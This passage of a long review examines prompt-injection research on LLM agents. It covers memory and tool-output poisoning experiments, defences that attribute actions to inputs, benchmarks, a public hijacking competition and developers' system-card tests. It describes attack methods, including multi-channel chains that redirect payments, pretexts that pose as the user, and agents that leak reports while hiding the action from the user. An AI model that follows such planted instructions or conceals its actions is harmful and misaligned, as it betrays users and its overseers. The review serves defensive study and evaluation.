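- storage: the agent has written the code to memory;
- relay: a second agent has read it from that memory;
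- execution: the code is in an outgoing message.

The job was always to summarise some material and email a report to a supervisor. The attacker wanted another report sent to an outside address. The legitimate report usually went out as well, so someone who checked only whether the supervisor had received it would have seen nothing wrong.

Wang ran the experiment 950 times on five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these runs, 764 used text and the other 186 mainly used PDFs. The table shows how many text attacks reached execution when the agents had no added defence.

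| Model | Poisoned memory record | Poisoned tool output | Two agents sharing memory | Attack that first seeks extra permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

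DeepSeek followed none of the 24 instructions in memory records and all 8 of those in tool outputs. Its overall rate of 25% describes neither channel well, and it depends on how many runs Wang included for each. As with GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, testing a single channel would have been misleading.

The two-agent scenario shows where each model stopped the attack, if it did. The first agent reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to memory, and the second works from that summary. The two Claude models read the instruction in all 40 of their runs but never copied the code into the summary, so the second agent never received it. GPT-5-mini kept the code out of 17 of its 20 summaries, and the attack succeeded in the other 3 runs. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek passed the code on every time, and the second agent always acted on it.

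With PDFs, most attacks on GPT-4o-mini failed at a later stage. The model wrote the code to memory in all six undefended runs, and the second agent read it each time but acted on it only once. PDF attacks on GPT-5-mini never succeeded, but only because the model never called the tool that opens PDFs.

### How far to trust the canary results

DeepSeek's contrast is too large to be due to chance in a small sample. The 95% interval is about 68% to 100% for 8 successes in 8 runs, and 0% to about 14% for 0 in 24. Wang also repeated the memory test in three batches over 17 days. However, the intervals treat the runs as independent, when the runs are closer to repeats of a few set-ups at temperature zero. The results show that DeepSeek reliably behaves this way in these scenarios, but they tell us much less about how it would behave in others.

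It is also doubtful that the channel explains the contrast. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live tool results, but the scenarios also differ in the material the agent works on, and the paper doesn't state that the attack wording was identical, as it was in the paired experiment by Sakib and colleagues. The PDF tests count against Wang's explanation, because DeepSeek, as the second agent, found the instruction in memory in nine undefended runs and followed it every time. In those runs another agent had written the record as part of a summary, whereas in the memory scenario Wang had placed it there before the session began. DeepSeek may therefore be reacting to how the record reads rather than to where it is stored.

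The same problem affects Wang's most striking claim about Claude, that it removes hostile instructions when it writes to memory but doesn't resist them when it reads. The evidence is that in 2 of 3 runs Claude Haiku 4.5, as the second agent, acted on instructions that GPT-4o-mini had stored. Wang calls this a pilot result, with an interval from 21% to 94%. Yet in the memory scenario the same model read a poisoned record 20 times and never acted on it.

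The software also searches only for the marker's exact code, so if an agent paraphrased the instruction and dropped the code, the run would count as stopped at the storage stage. Yang and colleagues avoid this by having a judge look for rewritten and partial versions too, although a judge can make mistakes that a text search can't. The software can also make the opposite error, since it would count a model that quoted the code while refusing as having obeyed.

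Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It states that the models received the instruction in "all 764 attacked runs", but 256 were clean controls with nothing planted in them, which leaves 508 attacked runs. It also reports a manual check of all 22 compromised text runs for false positives, but its results by scenario contain 49 successes. These discrepancies don't change DeepSeek's contrast, but the check for false positives may have missed more than half of the successes.

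Wang tested five models, all now old, on the same task. Each of the four defences Wang tested left at least one channel open. The method will probably be more useful than the reported rates, because a deployer can put a harmless code in a test document and follow it through their own system.

### Refusing to store an instruction and refusing to follow it

Larger studies support part of Wang's idea that a model can resist storing an instruction and still follow one already in memory. *Hidden in Memory* measured the stages separately. For the later stages, it placed hostile memories directly in storage to have enough cases even for models that rarely stored them.

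Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the texts designed to change its later actions, while GPT-5.5 stored 91.5%. Once the memory was in place and the user made a related request, the two models were much closer. Claude acted on 60% of the hostile memories it recalled, and GPT-5.5 on 79%. With recall at 94% and 96%, the estimated end-to-end rates are

- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 = 3.7%
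- GPT-5.5: 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 69%

Nearly all of Claude's advantage comes from the first stage. These products are approximate, because the texts a model stores may not be typical of those it later follows. The paper's end-to-end rates for such requests range from 3.0% to 66.0% across its six models. Both estimates also assume that the request is related to the planted memory. When it was unrelated, recall was only 13% to 18%.

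The write rate depends on both the model and the surrounding software. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when it ran with the document formatting and memory tools of other companies' assistants. Claude stayed comparatively resistant in more permissive set-ups, and the researchers think its safety training may be the reason.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, found that an agent's software can also affect what happens after a hostile instruction is stored. They ran the same three models from DeepSeek and Qwen in two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code. OpenClaw stored the instruction more often (73.7% against 66.9%), but Claude Code acted on it more often in a later session (81.7% against 55.5%). Claude Code's later rate is higher than its write rate, so it must be a share of the cases where the instruction was already in memory, not of all attempts. Multiplying the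 two rates gives about 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code, which makes Claude Code the more dangerous agent overall despite its lower write rate.

Format had a large effect at the first stage. OpenClaw stored the instruction 99.4% of the time when it arrived as plain text, 67.2% when the same content was in a PDF and 54.5% when it was in an image. The pattern was similar for Claude Code. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes directly into the agent's task, while a PDF or an image passes through a tool first and is more likely to be labeled as untrusted. If so, the channel partly explains the difference, although an agent may also misread some images.

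Huang and colleagues then added a reminder to the user's request, telling the agent to get the user's confirmation before saving rules from outside sources or disclosing information because of a stored rule. In the calendar tests, this cut the rate at which Claude Code stored rules from PDFs from 83.3% to 6.7%. But Claude Code acted on memories that were already poisoned 96.7% of the time, with or without the reminder. Measuring the two stages separately, rather than as one overall success rate, shows that a deployer who adds such a reminder to an agent already in use also has to check its memory.

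## Attributing a single action by removing inputs

An attack success rate is measured over many runs, so it can't identify the cause of a single action. Suppose a model obeys 5% of the instructions planted in emails, and an email assistant built on it forwards an invoice to an unfamiliar address. The context might have held the user's request, three emails, a policy document and a note from memory, and any of them could be responsible. A channel that rarely causes harm may still have caused this action. A document that completely determined the action may be harmless if it only supplied the address the user wanted.

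*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this second problem context attribution, the task of finding the parts of a context that led a model to generate a statement. Those parts need not support the statement, because a document can also cause an answer when the model misreads it. The test is to remove a passage and see whether the response becomes much less likely.

ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, records how probable the original response is each time, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the sentences' scores. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 such deletions were enough, whereas deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used that simpler procedure, leave-one-out attribution, as a comparison and warned that it could require too much computation. They also showed that context attribution could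 pick out text planted by an attacker.

### The leave-one-out score

An agent's context often contains only a handful of separate tool results, so removing them one at a time is more practical. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, built a defence on this idea. For a proposed action Y, a context C and one input X, the score is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A score of zero means that removing the input makes no difference. A negative score means that the input was holding the action back.

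Take some invented figures. An agent is about to email a payroll file to an outside address, and the probability of this action is 0.8. Without a certain retrieved document it would be 0.02, and without the user's request it would be 0.6. The scores, in natural logarithms, are

- document: ln(0.8 / 0.02) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69
- user's request: ln(0.8 / 0.6) ≈ 0.29

The document makes the action forty times as likely, while the request makes it only a third more likely. The agent would probably send the file even if the user had asked for nothing.

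CausalArmor flags an untrusted input S if its score comes too close to that of the user's request U:

Δ(S) / n > Δ(U) / n − τ

Here n is the number of tokens in the action, and τ is a margin that the deployer sets. With τ = 0, the rule flags any untrusted input that scores higher than the request, so it flags the document. With a larger τ, it flags more inputs. Dividing by n makes no difference when τ = 0, but otherwise it keeps a fixed margin comparable across long and short actions.

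The rule compares two scores because a low score for the request proves little by itself. An agent can fail to follow its task through incompetence, and then no single document will have a high score either.

CausalArmor runs this check only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It scores the request and each tool result. If it flags a result, a second language model rewrites that result to remove any instructions. The software also removes the agent's reasoning after that result, because it may already contain arguments for doing the attacker's task. The agent then chooses again. Without removing the reasoning, the average attack success rate was 1.75% instead of 0.29%.

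The method never removes the system prompt or the tool descriptions, which Kim and colleagues treat as trusted. Many models will follow an instruction in a tool description, but the method gives that instruction no score. CausalArmor could then allow the resulting action, or wrongly attribute it to a harmless tool result that happened to score higher than the request.

### CausalArmor's results

The table shows the results on AgentDojo with its standard attack text and τ = 0. Rates are in per cent, and the last column compares the time taken on harmless tasks with and without a defence.

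| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Utility without attack, undefended | Utility without attack, defended | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.5 | 0.6 | 53.6 | 56.3 | 1.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 82.5 | 1.27 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.1 | 0.1 | 92.8 | 86.6 | 1.22 |

With two other attack texts, the attack success rate under the defense never exceeded 0.5%. The defense lowered the utility of the two stronger models by six or seven points, though Kim and colleagues describe utility as close to the undefended level. The standard attack seldom worked on those two models even without the defense.

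DoomArena is a harder test, in which a second language model plays the attacker, reads the conversation and rewrites entries in a shop's product catalogue to fit what it reads. Over 115 retail tasks, each run five times, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate on Gemini-3-Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Utility without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the tasks took 38% longer. PiGuard, a trained detector of injected text, cut the attack success rate to 5.6% but lowered utility to 55.1%. A tougher attacker would also search for wording that kept the injected text's attribution score low.

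These results are for a whole defence and don't establish that the scores identify the right input, because a detector that flagged everything would also stop most attacks. CausalArmor's modest slowdown suggests that it didn't flag everything, since PromptArmor, which cleans all tool results, took about twice as long as no defence.

The scores also call for caution as explanations because they describe a different model from the one that chose the action. Computing them requires the probability of one exact action under several altered contexts, which the companies that sell access to leading models typically don't provide. CausalArmor instead uses a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, to compute the probability of that action. This is efficient because the software can send all the altered contexts in one batch.

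Kim and colleagues defend the substitution by citing *AttriBoT* (2024), which found that leave-one-out scores correlate at 0.94 between models differing tenfold in size. *AttriBoT* also reports that smaller stand-ins are less faithful to the target model. When Kim and colleagues tried several stand-ins for Gemini-3-Pro, those with over 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks, and the Gemma family, which comes from the same developer, offered the best balance of speed and security. Counting the attacks stopped is the right way to test a defence, but it is a weak test of whether a stand-in explains the target model's behaviour. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash reacted in opposite ways when the same instruction moved between channels, so one model's sensitivity to an input may be a poor guide to another's.

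### What the theoretical bound assumes

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps in the task and M is the number of malicious actions the agent could take. β is the margin by which the agent's log probability for the right action exceeds that for any malicious one after the suspicious text is removed. γ is the margin by which the cleaned text supports the right action more than any malicious one. The proof assumes that β and γ are positive at every step.

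In another invented example, with ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is 50 × e⁻⁸, or about 1.7%. If β + γ is 3 instead, the limit is about 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. So the bound is informative only if the margins are large.

It also assumes that the cleaning works. The proof shows that attacks will be rare if the agent is well behaved and the rewritten text no longer favours the attacker, but it doesn't show that the detector finds the right text to rewrite. To support the assumptions, the paper cites high utility without attacks and a chart in which the planted text loses its influence after cleaning. Both are evidence about typical cases, whereas β and γ describe the worst step and the most tempting malicious action.

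### Re-running the agent with weakened text

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) needs no probabilities because it runs the agent's own model twice. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software reruns the model on the same history, with every tool output rewritten so that the model is less likely to follow it as a command. By default, the rewriting turns structured data into ordinary sentences and direct orders into reports of what a text says. If the model proposes the same call again, the call goes ahead. If it proposes the same function with different details, another language model checks whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it no longer proposes that function, the software blocks the call.

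The second run keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged, because two independent runs can differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. The agent continues its actual task using the original text. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini work only from the weakened text, its utility without attacks was 61.8%, compared with 70.6% for the full method.

On AgentDojo, none of four fixed attacks succeeded against any of four models. Running time nearly tripled, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds per task on Gemini-2.5 Flash, and token use about doubled on Llama-3.3-70B. The evaluation excluded 62 of 944 attack cases, in which either the attack needed no tool call or the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside text contained.

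An automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per case then succeeded against AttriGuard in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama. MELON, another defence that had stopped every fixed attack on the same sample with Gemini, failed in 82% of cases. All the successes against AttriGuard involved getting the agent to visit a certain website. The agent could easily treat the visit as useful research, so the attacker didn't need to give an order that AttriGuard could weaken.

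AttriGuard's attribution is coarser than CausalArmor's because it weakens all the outside material together. It can show that an action depended on that material, but not which document was responsible.

### Testing the pending action when a tool returns

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, run their test each time a tool, search or memory returns something, before the agent takes its next action. Their software compares up to four rehearsals in which no tool call takes effect. Two of them use the user's real request, and the other two replace it with a question asking whether the outside text is trying to control the agent. In each pair, one rehearsal keeps the outside text as it arrived and one deletes the passages that seem to be giving orders. The main score keeps the user's request in place:

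score = share of rehearsals proposing the action with the original text − share with the cleaned text

The reported tests run each kind of rehearsal once, so the score is 1 if removing the passages makes the action disappear. The software raises an alarm if the action disappears and the substitute question confirms that the same passages were suggesting an action. It also checks for a gradual shift across three successive tool returns, and for a later action that matches an earlier suspicious suggestion. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

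With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded in 949 cases on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, and the agents completed an average of 76.1% of user tasks under attack. That version of AgentDojo has 949 cases in total, so each case was apparently tried with only one of the study's three kinds of attack. On harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max, the method took 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

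The method did less well on tasks designed to separate the planted text from its effect by up to 24 steps, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. In half of those tasks, the planted text was meant to make the agent quietly collect more data than the user had asked for. Without the check for gradual shifts, the number of these attacks that succeeded rose from 7 of 48 to 43 of 48, because no single step looked wrong. In a separate test of attacks on the method itself, 2 of 19 succeeded. Both gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for the method to remove and the score stayed at zero.

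Zhang and colleagues also tested the two rival methods. The table gives the average attack success rate against each defence and the share of harmless tasks in which the defence wrongly intervened, both as percentages.

| Model | CausalArmor: attacks | CausalArmor: wrong interventions | AttriGuard: attacks | AttriGuard: wrong interventions | AgentSentry: attacks | AgentSentry: wrong interventions |
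|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 57.7 | 4.2 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.0 | 45.4 | 1.5 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.0 | 66.0 | 7.3 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard perform much worse here than in their own papers. The agents use different models, and AttriGuard's original tests excluded the cases it wasn't designed for. Teams also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. I am reluctant to rank the three on this evidence, but the gap suggests that a near-zero rate reported in a method's own paper may not hold with a different model or implementation.

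### Influence is not permission

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks it up, and the number it finds rightly has a large influence on the payment. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how CausalArmor's score reacts to this kind of innocent dependence in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They rebuilt the score from the published description because they had no released code for the part they wanted to examine.

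In 24 constructed cases, the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary detail changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. Each action's score was the support it got from the request minus the support it got from the untrusted text, so a lower score looks more like an attack. Moving the detail to the tool result lowered the score in all 24 cases, with both Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B as the scoring model. With Llama, the average fall was 1.18. An action the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, scored only 0.53 lower than the authorised action that relied on the tool.

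The score contained some information about attacks, but it depended more on where a detail came from than on whether the user had approved the action. At τ = 0, the Llama scores flagged 62.5% of authorised actions and 75.0% of unauthorised ones. A threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

These cases were constructed to expose the problem, so the rates don't predict how often it would occur in use. A false alarm from CausalArmor may also do little damage, since the rewriting is meant to keep facts such as account numbers. But when someone investigates an incident, a high score shows only that the agent used a document. A person or a separate rule still has to decide whether the agent was entitled to use it that way.

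AttriGuard had a related difficulty when Ahad and colleagues added outside text that conflicted with the user's wishes. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that chance could explain. It was more useful in complete runs on 14 other tasks, where the unauthorised outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. The agent often returned to the right action after a block, so the verdict on a single call was a poor predictor of how the task would end.

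### Inputs that overlap or combine

Removing one input at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. Suppose two documents contain the same hostile instruction, and the action has probability 0.8 with both present, 0.78 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. Each document scores only ln(0.8 / 0.78), or about 0.03, because the other copy is still there. Removing both gives a score of ln(0.8 / 0.02), or about 3.69. If the user's request scores 0.29, the rule flags neither document, although together they are almost entirely responsible for the action.

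The opposite happens when an attack needs both documents. If the probability falls to 0.02 whenever either is missing, each scores 3.69, and adding the scores counts the same effect twice.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread an instruction over several inputs so thinly that none stands out. They think this would be hard in practice, because some passage usually has to turn the preparation into an order, and that passage gets a high score. CausalArmor withstood the multi-step attacks in AgentDojo, but those weren't designed to divide influence evenly across inputs. AttriGuard is less vulnerable to duplicated instructions because it weakens every copy at once.

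Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, are a more principled solution. They average an input's effect over every combination of the other inputs. In the duplicate example, each document would get half of the joint effect, about 1.84. The number of combinations doubles with every added input and reaches 1,024 for ten inputs, so researchers usually work from a sample. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can fail when a model's output varies from run to run.

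### From single actions to channels

No published study appears to add such scores up into a risk estimate for each channel. Several come close but measure something else. *AgentSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to estimate how much each tool contributed to a response, which measures usefulness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) looks for the step that caused a failure by repeating steps and watching how the outcomes change. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) does distinguish actions driven by memory from those driven by tool outputs, but tests this on only eight constructed examples. In a case study of the agent OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues covered calendar, drive, email, file and web content and counted alarms in 113 of 120 attacks, but these are detection rates for attacks that the team planted.

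Deleting a document removes its content as well as its origin. To isolate the effect of origin, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, kept a statement's content and position fixed and changed only whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. This alone seldom changed the next action of the open models they tested. Over 450 tasks, the agents' actions differed in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the right decision and 1.7% where it supported it.

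Memory makes it even harder to attribute an action to a channel. Suppose an agent saves an instruction from an email to memory and follows it a week later. Removing the memory note will prevent the action, so the note will get the high score. The email can't be tested this way because it is no longer in the context. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tries to trace the origin by having language models read the record of the run. When they disagree, another model chooses between the candidates and is told to skip any that only relay something established earlier. This could lead back to the email if the record goes back far enough, but the result is a judgement about the record, and the paper doesn't claim to identify what happened inside the acting model.

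## Benchmarks, competitions and developers' own tests

Experiments that swap the same text between channels, such as the one by Sakib and colleagues, isolate the effect of a channel but test a narrow range of conditions. Benchmarks, public competitions and developers' pre-release tests cover a much wider range, with hundreds of tools, thousands of attack texts and attackers who learn from their failures.

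Most of these tests, however, vary the tasks, the attack texts and the attacker's effort along with the channel, so a difference between two rows of results does not isolate the channel's effect.

Varying the text has one advantage, because a fixed text may suit one channel better than another and a real attacker would adapt the wording to each. Published tests seldom put equal effort into every channel. If they did, the rates would estimate what a capable attacker could achieve through each, which is arguably more useful to a deployer than the effect of location alone.

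Developers usually report results by product setting, such as coding, browsing or computer use. They often call a setting a "surface", a word many researchers use for a channel. One setting can contain several channels, as when a coding agent may read source files, terminal output, tool descriptions and web pages in one job.

### Attacks at each stage of tool use

Agent Security Bench, an early collection from 2024, tested four categories of attack in a simulated environment. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs real tools over MCP. It has 2,000 attack cases, built from 65 tasks and 405 tools, and sorts the attacks by the stage of tool use at which they act.

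| Stage | What the attacker controls | Examples | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A tool's name or description | A name like a trusted tool's, a boast that the tool is the best, a planted instruction | The agent picks the attacker's tool or carries out the instruction |
| Calling | The inputs a tool asks for | A request for information the tool doesn't need | The agent supplies the information |
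| Response | A tool's output or a document it retrieves | Text posing as the user, a false error message, a referral to another tool, a planted instruction | The agent carries out the instruction or calls the other tool |

The stages are hard to compare because the failures in the last column differ in severity, yet each counts as one success for the attacker. An agent fails at the calling stage if it tells a tool which language model it runs on, and at the response stage if it shuts down a program on a stranger's orders, which is far worse.

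The wording also changes between stages. In the published examples, the same final instruction appears in a tool's description, in two kinds of false tool output and in a retrieved document. It is stated plainly in the description, but in the other three it follows a pretext, such as a claim to be the user. If attacks through the tool outputs succeeded more often, the pretexts might be the reason.

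The highest attack success rate in the benchmark was 75.8%. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that stronger models were more vulnerable, which they attribute to those models' greater skill at calling tools and following instructions.

### Direct attacks, altered environments and altered tools

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Their benchmark contains 3,876 attack tasks in two separate sets. In the direct set, the user is the attacker and asks the agent to do something harmful, sometimes with help from planted text. In the indirect set, an honest user makes a legitimate request and a third party attacks in one of three ways:

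- environment injection, which alters something the agent finds during its work, such as an email;
- tool injection, which alters a tool's description;
- skill injection, which alters a skill, a set of written instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of job.

An automated attacker chose the text and where to place it for each goal, revised both after failures and drew on a library of more than 200 strategies. Ordinary code then checked the state of the simulated service, for instance whether a payment had gone through.

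Among indirect attacks, those in skills and tool descriptions succeeded more often than those in the environment. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat skills and tool descriptions as part of themselves and the environment as external. This fits the idea that agents give text near the system prompt some of that prompt's authority, but DTap doesn't test the idea directly because the goals and texts differ between the groups. The pattern also varied by agent and domain. OpenClaw was much less vulnerable to tool injection than agents built with the OpenAI Agents SDK or Google ADK toolkits. In financial services, agents often ignored even obvious instructions in tool descriptions.

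Google ADK had the highest indirect attack success rate, at 55.7%, while OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest direct rate, at 59.6%. Even Claude Code, the most resistant agent, had a rate above 25%. These comparisons don't separate the software's effect from the model's, since different agents ran on different models. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, which ran the same models in several frameworks, are better evidence about the software.

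OpenAI's toolkit, Claude Code and OpenClaw were more vulnerable to direct attacks than indirect ones, while the Gemini-based agents were more vulnerable to indirect attacks. The direct-attack rate mainly measures whether an agent will help a malicious user, so it matters much less to a company whose only users are trusted staff.

DTap's attack success rates are also likely to be higher than those of a benchmark with fixed attack texts, because Chen and colleagues kept attacks that their automated attacker had optimised against a stand-in agent. Most of the attacks had therefore already worked at least once. This makes the benchmark a demanding test, but its 55.7% success rate doesn't estimate how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed.

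### Attacks that use several channels at once

Some attacks need more than one channel. In one type of attack in MCP Security Bench, the attacker praises a tool in its description and also makes the tool ask for information it doesn't need. The praise leaks nothing by itself, and the request leaks nothing unless the agent calls the tool. The chance of a leak is

P(leak) = P(agent picks the tool) × P(agent supplies the information, if it picks the tool)

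In an invented example without the praise, the agent picks the tool 20% of the time and then supplies the information 70% of the time, so the chance of a leak is 14%. With the praise, it picks the tool 60% of the time, and the chance of a leak rises to 42%. Separate tests would give 0% for the praise and 14% for the request, and their sum would miss most of the risk.

Chen and colleagues found that agents were particularly vulnerable to combined attacks. In one example, a calendar note instructs the agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document. An email has added an item that changes the user's emergency contact, and a Slack message has added another that sends a deposit to that contact. Each item looks like ordinary office work, but together they send the deposit to the attacker. In another example, a skill contains a destructive command, a tool description instructs the agent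 to use that skill when it sees a certain word, and an email supplies the word. Removing any one of the three would stop the attack.

The combined risk from several channels therefore need not equal the sum of their separate risks. It can be lower even when attacks don't interact, because two attacks can both succeed in the same run. If two independent attacks each succeed 20% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, not 40%. A second suspicious instruction might also make the agent less likely to follow the first. A deployer can learn which of these happens only by testing channels together as well as separately, and the number of combinations grows quickly, with 15 pairs and 20 groups of three for just six channels.

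### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several developers and government AI institutes from Britain and the United States. 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

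Each scenario began partway through a conversation and gave attackers one place to write. They could read the conversation, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could try again after seeing the agent's response. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the action and give a final answer that hid it from the user.

| Setting | Scenarios | Where attackers could write | Attack success rate |
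|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Fields in tool outputs, such as messages and reviews | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Parts of a web page, such as sidebars and advertisements | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes | 2.51% |

The published 95% intervals are at most about 0.3 points wide and don't overlap. But they assume that attempts are independent, when a few skilled people made a large share of the successful ones and reused what worked. People also chose which scenarios to attack, so the effort differed between settings. Computer use had only eight scenarios, so one or two unusually easy ones could change the order. Three of the 13 models couldn't read images and weren't tested on computer use, so the settings don't cover the same models.

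Dziemian and colleagues say that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate was 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in tool use. But their figures show a second, much larger exception: Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. These results seem to show an interaction between model and channel like the one Sakib and colleagues measured, although Dziemian and colleagues' design can't separate it from differences in attacker effort.

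The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the final answer, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. The 16% is the relevant figure for a deployer who wants to prevent harm whether or not the user notices it. Attackers could also try a text privately before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% over the whole competition, while dividing by the 67,634 formal submissions would give 12.8%.

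More capable models seemed slightly safer, but the correlation was weak and statistically insignificant (r = −0.31), and MCP Security Bench found that more capable models were less safe. A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

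Dziemian and colleagues also ranked the attackers' strategies in each setting of the competition, and only one strategy appeared in the top three of more than one setting. A swap that uses the same text in every channel may therefore misjudge the risk from some channels. However, one template worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

An attack's success rate also depends on which model it first worked against. The researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks that beat weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

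### Product settings in developers' system cards

Developers report their safety tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives detailed results by product setting. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Anthropic ran the same 40 coding scenarios twice, once with the older version of Shade and once with a version that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. For browsing, it used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

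| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% (31 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 scenarios) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% (38 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 scenarios) |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% (2 scenarios) | 0.07% (2 scenarios) |
| Browsing | 110 | 10 | 2.64% (10 scenarios) | 0% (0 scenarios) |

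The percentages count attempts, and the figures in brackets count scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The main safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browsing test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The card has no separate figure for connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email or a company's files. The closest substitute is the figure for tool use in a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions.

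That benchmark ranks the settings in the opposite order. Attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Computer use was thus more than ten times as vulnerable as coding, whereas with Shade, coding was over a hundred times as vulnerable as computer use. Both sets of figures are for the same model and come from the same document, so a deployer can't use either to conclude that one setting is inherently more dangerous.

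In the two coding rows, changing only the attacker raised the rate without safeguards from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1, from 2.68% to 90.93% for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.47% for Claude Sonnet 5 (all with extended reasoning on). Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Anthropic regards the stronger test as more permissive than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. But Anthropic plans to use it as its main coding test from now on, so a sudden rise in the rates in later cards may not mean that the models have become worse.

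Press coverage can easily present differences between such rows as an effect of the channel. VentureBeat praised the Claude Opus 4.8 card for separating its results by setting, and reported that attacks in coding succeeded on 7.03% of attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. It then attributed the much worse browser result to the "same class of attack" moving into a browser. But VentureBeat also reported that the coding attacks came from Shade, while the browser attacks came from professional human testers working on different tasks.

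### When another model answers

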